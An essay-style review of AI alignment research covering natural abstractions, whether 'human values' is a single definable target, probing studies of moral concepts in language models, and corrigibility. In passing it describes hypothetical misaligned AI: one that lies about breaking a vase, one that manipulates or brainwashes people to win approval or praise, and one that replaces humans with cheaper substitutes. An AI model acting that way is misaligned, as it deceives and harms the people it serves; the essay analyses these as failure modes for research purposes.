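Some researchers ask whether different networks converge at all. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues that proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best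 match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs between two networks many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. The apparent convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared. Different networks still placed the same inputs close together, but the distances between those inputs did not match.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that studies of convergence disagree partly because they use different criteria for what counts as the same representation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained networks were more similar (0.864) than trained ones (0.612) on a global measure of the kind Gröger and colleagues criticise, so much of the similarity seems to come from the networks' shared design. Agreement about neighbours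 may be enough for two networks to place "kindness" near "generosity", but it does not show that they draw the same boundary around "human values".

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more specific test. The researchers trained probes to read ethical theories such as utilitarianism from one model's activations, then applied them to another model's. Probes moved between a Llama model and a Qwen model did 32.5 to 47.6 percent worse than probes trained on the target model, and no better than guessing from overall frequencies. This is some evidence against a universal representation of ethics, though a probe can also fail because the second model arranges the same information differently.

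Even a single network may have no one correct list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Some researchers hoped that a long enough list would reveal the network's basic concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this using eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with lists of 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. When they moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some improved the smaller one's performance, so its list had been incomplete. Others mostly repeated information it already had.

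Leask and colleagues then trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 features learned by one of the earlier ones. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others. So the longer lists were not made up of indivisible concepts either. This fits Steiner's picture of many overlapping concepts, but it may instead result from how sparse autoencoders are trained. They score better when they use fewer features at a time, so they tend to learn "blue square" as one feature even if the network represents "blue" and "square" separately. Leask and colleagues leave open whether a network has a correct list of concepts that some other method could find.

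The experiments closest to the subject test whether language models reduce morality to a single scale from good to bad. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five moral concerns from a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used short scenarios to find a direction in the models' activations for each concern, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In seven models trained only to predict text, all 35 combinations of model and concern showed a measurable separation, though sometimes a weak one. Across 14 models, pushing the activations along these directions shifted answers to a moral questionnaire roughly linearly in 68 of 70 cases. Later training strengthened the care direction in one Llama model and weakened all five directions in one Qwen model. Which concept is easiest to read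 from the activations therefore depends partly on how developers train the model, which is some evidence against the idea that the world fixes a single ranking.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concerns and found that their directions were distinct but related. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. The experiment also covered dilemmas that set two concerns against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Most of the direction for each dilemma was specific to the conflict and not explained by the two concerns. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the tension itself and not a settled verdict. The probes for the six concerns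 used only 32 pairs of training examples each, so the exact figures may not be very reliable.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on examples from one ethical theory and tested them on another. If models used a single scale, the probes should have transferred about equally well in every case. But a probe trained on duty-based ethics was right 67 percent of the time on questions of virtue, while one trained on common-sense morality was right only 51 percent of the time on questions of justice, about the same as guessing. In later checks by the same researchers, however, rewording the scenarios often changed the predictions, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not make the models' ethical judgments more accurate. The probes may therefore have partly detected the wording of the questions.

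Two further studies used Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) and *Steering Geometry* (2026) both found roughly this arrangement among the directions for values in language models. In *Dual Mechanisms*, two dimensions captured 72.5 percent of the variation among ten values. This suggests that models learn an organised representation of how human values relate, but the same representation could fit people with opposite priorities.

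Together, these studies make a single scale from good to bad look unlikely, but they don't show that models have several concepts of "human values" in Steiner's sense. Care and loyalty are parts of what someone values, so one account of a person's values could include both and specify how much each matters. Steiner's candidates are rival accounts of the whole person, and a model could combine many separate moral directions into only one such account.

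## Wentworth's position on what people value and on values themselves

Wentworth does not appear to have answered "Take 4" directly, and someone else wrote *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*. But in October 2022, two months before Steiner's post, Wentworth drew a distinction in a forum discussion that bears on Steiner's argument. He wrote that the "inputs to human values" are natural abstractions, while he was agnostic about whether "human values" are one too. He admitted that *Alignment By Default* had explained the difference poorly. He has since written more about what values are.

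### The things people care about

The inputs to human values are the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. Wentworth uses his claim that these are natural abstractions to resolve a puzzle. Someone who wants to protect a forest cares about the actual trees, not about seeing pictures of trees. But "tree" is a summary that minds make, and an AI might summarise the same atoms differently. Its model of the world might then contain nothing that corresponds to what the person wants to protect. If "tree" is a natural abstraction, the person and the AI divide up the world in the same way, and the AI can protect the trees themselves.

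Wentworth later explained that his original 70 percent estimate covered both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the claim that the inputs to human values are natural, and he raised it to at least 85 percent. Neither figure covers human values themselves. However, he assumed that human values have a simple embedding when he gave the training step 10 to 20 percent. Multiplying that estimate by either figure therefore leaves out the chance that values have a simple embedding if their inputs do.

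Wentworth's main reason for doubt is that values vary much more between cultures than the concept "tree" does. A commenter replied that such disagreements also show how much people share. For instance, people need a common concept of liberty to argue about why it matters and how much of it to give up for other things. In a discussion of *People who want different things might make different abstractions*, a participant similarly observed that two people with different tastes still agree on what food is. The commenter who raised liberty acknowledged that concepts shared among people are only modest evidence about AI, because cultures have influenced one another and human minds are all much alike.

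All three models of the woman who buys the cheapest chicken take the same concepts as inputs: chickens, money, suffering and her family. An AI that had these concepts could understand each model perfectly and be no closer to knowing which one to follow. The same problem came up in the discussion of *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, where someone proposed that the phrase should mean the kinds of things a human-like mind can want. Another participant objected that such minds can want chocolate cake, but we can't tell from this whether cake matters more than avoiding disease.

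Natural inputs therefore give people and AIs a shared vocabulary for stating goals, but do not determine which goal to choose. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth explains that an AI would still need this vocabulary to follow instructions reliably, because without it nobody could translate the words into the AI's concepts. He has also argued that values need not be a natural abstraction for the default path to work, and only need to be short to describe for a system that already has many natural abstractions.

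A made-up case shows roughly how many labels this could save. Suppose an AI has about a million concepts, so that naming one takes 20 bits, and every wrong candidate disagrees with the right one on at least 1 percent of cases. If "human values" is one of the million, about 1,800 correct labels will leave less than a 1 percent chance of picking a wrong concept. If the AI has only the inputs, and a person's values consist of 50 of them with a 5-bit weight for each, the description takes 1,250 bits and developers need about 87,000 labels, which they could still collect. Real values are probably harder to describe, since the weight someone gives to money or comfort changes with circumstances. The labels also still have to be correct.

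The inputs may also be less secure than Wentworth's examples suggest. One commenter asked whether an AI's safety could depend on borderline cases, such as whether a palm tree is a tree. The reply was that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that a natural abstraction describes a cluster's centre and spread without needing an exact boundary. The commenter answered that the centre and spread would shift slightly with the training data, and that an AI's decisions could depend on exactly the cases where the shift matters. This is probably harmless for trees but more worrying for "human", because an AI told to keep humans alive might replace them with something that needs fewer resources and meets its own version of the concept. Wentworth expects that outcome if natural abstraction fails badly, but a powerful enough AI might find such a substitute even if its concept were only slightly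 wrong.

Many inputs are also less like "tree" than like "easy to understand", Yudkowsky's example of a concept that depends on the mind that holds it. A participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* pointed out that people care a lot about being happy, avoiding pain and having some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that wanted only to reduce the amount of blue in the universe would hardly need to refer to itself. Another participant thought an outside observer could still learn such concepts, just as a person could study an alien species and predict what it finds easy or values. This seems right for an AI that has plenty of data about people, but the AI would learn "pain" because humans are part of its environment, so "pain" is natural in a weaker sense than "tree". Wentworth thought niceness and cooperation were more likely than "human values"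 to be natural abstractions, but he similarly conceded that this might be true only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

### Values as whatever people mean by the phrase

A reply to Wentworth's October 2022 comment distinguished two claims. One is that human values are such a simple and common concept that many alien civilisations would form it too. The other is that anyone who studies humans closely will form a concept of whatever humans mean by "human values". The reply illustrated the difference with shapes. Most civilisations would think of a sphere, but few would think of the exact shape of a human body unless they met humans, and then they would soon have a shorthand for it.

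Wentworth thought that human values are like the body rather than the sphere. That would be a problem for plans that rely on training alone to make an AI care about people, since nothing would draw its goals towards human values. It would be enough for Wentworth's preferred plan, in which developers find the concept of human values inside the AI and make it the target. But Wentworth also expected several valid answers to what one person values, and several valid ways of combining different people's answers. He hoped that human usage would pick out one correct way of thinking about values, "or at least a short list of such ways".

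A short list would help with part of Steiner's problem. If there were three ways to describe a person's values and four ways to combine the values of different people, the makers would have only twelve candidates. They could consider what the world would look like under each one and reject any that led somewhere terrible. A short list would also rule out the continuum that Steiner thought possible.

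But someone still has to choose from the list. The list of the woman's values has only three entries, and more data about her will not reveal which of them an AI should serve. Being on the list also doesn't make a concept a good target. One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* imagined an AI that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase, and expected it to produce displays of virtue and signals of group loyalty with little real improvement in the world. A short list is compatible with Steiner's conclusion that the structure of the world settles most of the choice of values but leaves some of it to the AI's makers.

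### Whether one description is correct

A principled way to cut the list of abstractions to one would further weaken Steiner's argument. Steiner and Wentworth had discussed this earlier in 2022. Steiner said that human values are messy, and that any rule for deciding which of a person's intuitions are values and which are biases is messy too. Wentworth answered that the distinction probably looks messy because nobody has found the right definition yet. He compared it to the value of a nail, which depends on countless details of what people are building. But a competitive market in which nail makers have reputations will produce valuable nails, and economists can describe such a market with simple mathematics.

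Steiner objected that markets do this only in conditions fairly close to today's, and would stop if factory owners became too clever or technology changed too much. Wentworth replied that the mathematics also shows when a market will fail. That is an advantage, but nobody has an equivalent theory for values. Another participant, who sided with Steiner, doubted that such a theory would settle the matter, because scientists might learn exactly how a brain forms its preferences and still not know what an AI should do when those preferences conflict. Telling the AI to do whatever the person will approve of afterwards gives it a reason to brainwash them. People therefore have to decide how an AI should treat their conflicting preferences, and they will use those same preferences to decide.

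In 2025 Wentworth gave a more definite account of one person's values, building on a model by Hutter and Everitt. In his account, people have good and bad feelings, which the brain treats only as evidence of what they value, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature. If someone keeps feeling good around sports cars, and nothing else they value explains it, the brain concludes that they value sports cars. The model accounts for two facts that are hard to explain together: people can value things that did not exist when humans evolved, yet most of them avoid heroin even though it would feel very good.

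If the account is right, the woman's purchases and statements are both imperfect evidence of something else, which her own brain is also trying to work out. One description of her would then be more accurate than the others, contrary to what Steiner argues. Wentworth says that whether people work this way is an empirical question, and that if they don't, even approximately, "values" in his sense probably don't exist. He compares this to a farmer who wants a new hen to be third in the pecking order. The wish makes sense only if the hens form an order, with at most a few exceptions. If most of them pecked one another in circles, there would be no third place.

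*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, another of Wentworth's essays, also uses consistency as the test, but in a different way. It describes a computer-generated video of an unfamiliar object. The object exists only in the video, but viewers can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. If values are real in this sense, a person has them to the extent that the signs of them fit together. The signs of the woman's values fit together well when they concern feeding her family and badly when they concern chicken, so there may be a fact about whether she values feeding her family but none about whether she values chicken.

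In November 2025, Wentworth was still unsure whether human values are "A Thing at all". In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, he proposed that people can look for their values by noticing what they long for when they imagine it. He contrasted these values with "goodness", the messages people spread about what others ought to value. His example was gay men whose societies told them their attraction to men was wrong. The messages made many of them ashamed or lonely but did little to change whom they wanted.

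Several readers thought that Wentworth was describing desires. One was committed to helping sick friends but felt mainly annoyed at the thought of driving over with their groceries. Another asked about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals. Wentworth answered that the sadist would have practical reasons to hold back, such as wanting to keep friends. But he accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. Many people would not want an AI to pursue values in that sense, even if Wentworth had described them accurately. The disagreement also supports Steiner's first premise, since careful readers of one short essay used "values" for at least two different things.

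### What people say about their values

Wentworth had accepted a version of the problem with rival concepts much earlier. A commenter on the original 2020 essay argued that an AI good enough at prediction to learn a concept of human values would also learn similar concepts, including what people say about values and probably what each of several groups says about them. Human feedback consists largely of things people say, so these concepts would fit the feedback better than human values would. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that one fits best. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. His estimate of 10 to 20 percent for the training step came mainly from this problem.

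This is worse than the difficulty Steiner describes. When several concepts are reasonable readings of what someone values, carefully chosen examples can distinguish them. But if the feedback records what people say, the labels favour the wrong concept wherever people's words differ from their values. If the AI assumes that one label in ten is wrong, four such labels multiply the odds in favour of the wrong concept by more than 6,000. More feedback of the same kind makes the AI more confident in the wrong concept.

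The rivals are also worse targets than Steiner's candidates, which describe what a person wants. People might reasonably choose some of those candidates, but hardly anyone would want an AI to maximise what people say about their values, because it could succeed by changing what they say. The woman's stated principles are a decent guide to how farms should treat animals, but an AI that optimised only for her statements could leave the farms as they are and persuade her to praise them.

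The commenter suggested temporarily removing the AI's concepts of what people say, so that training would settle on human values instead. Those concepts might be easier to find than human values, but the commenter did not expect the idea to work. One difficulty is that much of the evidence about what people value comes from what they say, so the makers would have to remove the AI's tendency to treat words as the goal while keeping its ability to learn from them.

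### Giving the AI a narrower goal

Some people respond to this by giving the AI a different goal. A commenter on Steiner's post, *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*, argued that natural abstractions need only be good enough for a limited technical task. The proposed task was making uploads, which are working copies of human minds in computers. The AI would have to understand what it means to avoid strange side effects, refrain from reshaping the world along the way, and shut down safely when finished. The uploads could then work on the harder problem of aligning an AI with everything people care about.

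This reply fits well with what Wentworth is most confident about. To avoid side effects, an AI mainly needs to know which things people care about, so that it can leave them alone, and not how much each one matters. If someone asks for a lit candle, an AI that knows people care about their houses has good reason not to burn one down, whether or not it can rank houses against gardens. But a difficult task will change something whatever the AI does, so the AI has to judge which changes are acceptable. The plan therefore reduces the need for a concept of human values without removing it, and it works best for tasks that affect little of the world.

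Another commenter wanted an AI aligned with their own values rather than with human values. They expected the two to differ widely even after long reflection, since human values include disgust and favouring one's own group. The first commenter answered that someone who builds the first such AI to serve only themselves is taking over the world, unless their values include returning control to others. On this view, "human values" means an arrangement for sharing influence that everyone could agree to work towards. The first commenter accepted that uploads would raise the same issue, since they would act on their own values, and called this a governance problem. The exchange adds another meaning of "human values" to the list, which research on a single person's mind would not reveal.

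Wentworth has changed his preferred target too. In late 2022 he wrote that it was probably better to aim for corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, than to aim directly for human values. A nearly corrigible AI might help its makers fix the remaining errors, which would give them more room for mistakes. He also expected corrigibility, unlike human values, to have a simple mathematical description, which would make it easier to check that researchers had found the right concept inside an AI.

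Steiner names corrigibility as another target that could have too many natural abstractions, and Wentworth's later work describes at least three versions of it. In Paul Christiano's version, the ways an AI can earn a good rating fall into two groups. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase can admit it, or it can secretly buy an identical one and lie. Half-hearted attempts to hide the damage get poor ratings, so few highly rated strategies lie in between. Yudkowsky's version is the attitude an AI would want in a second AI it was building, if it knew it might make mistakes in the design. Wentworth and Lorell start from how people divide up a problem, where a good solution to one part does not disrupt the others and lets people see what it is doing. These ideas overlap, and an AI that satisfied any of them might be reasonably safe, which would make choosing among them less dangerous than choosing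 between rival sets of values. But nobody has yet shown that any of the three is a natural abstraction.

### Pointing before choosing

Wentworth made his most direct statement on the choice of values in the discussion of *Don’t use the phrase “human values”*, and expanded his comments into *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, published on 16 November 2025. He thinks the question of which values an AI should have is mostly not central to the technical problem. The main problem is understanding how minds work and how to point them reliably at anything at all. He deliberately keeps the phrase "human values" vague to keep newcomers from arguing about whether the AI should follow love, the Bible or something else. He compares such arguments to a committee planning a nuclear power station that spends most of its time on the colour of the bicycle shed, because everyone has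 an opinion about that.

Wentworth also keeps the term vague because, when he writes about human psychology, he uses "values" as a placeholder for something he cannot yet define, which he thinks is different from preferences, goals and morals. A critic replied that readers will not know it is a placeholder, and suggested "alignment target" or "developer's goal" when the subject is AI. Wentworth largely agreed and said he usually prefers such terms where they fit.

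There is a good case for this order of work, because the choice of goal hardly matters if developers cannot make an AI pursue it. In the 2024 discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth wrote that he did not expect current training methods to point an AI robustly in any direction its builders intended. He placed more hope in redirecting an AI's internal search process. Developers could then examine the candidate goals and select one.

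The two problems are harder to separate if Steiner is right about how similar the candidates are. A method that reliably aims an AI at "trees" and not "cars" may still be too coarse to distinguish a person's considered judgement from the principles they state in front of others. Developers would have to study how finely the candidates differ before they could tell whether their method was precise enough.
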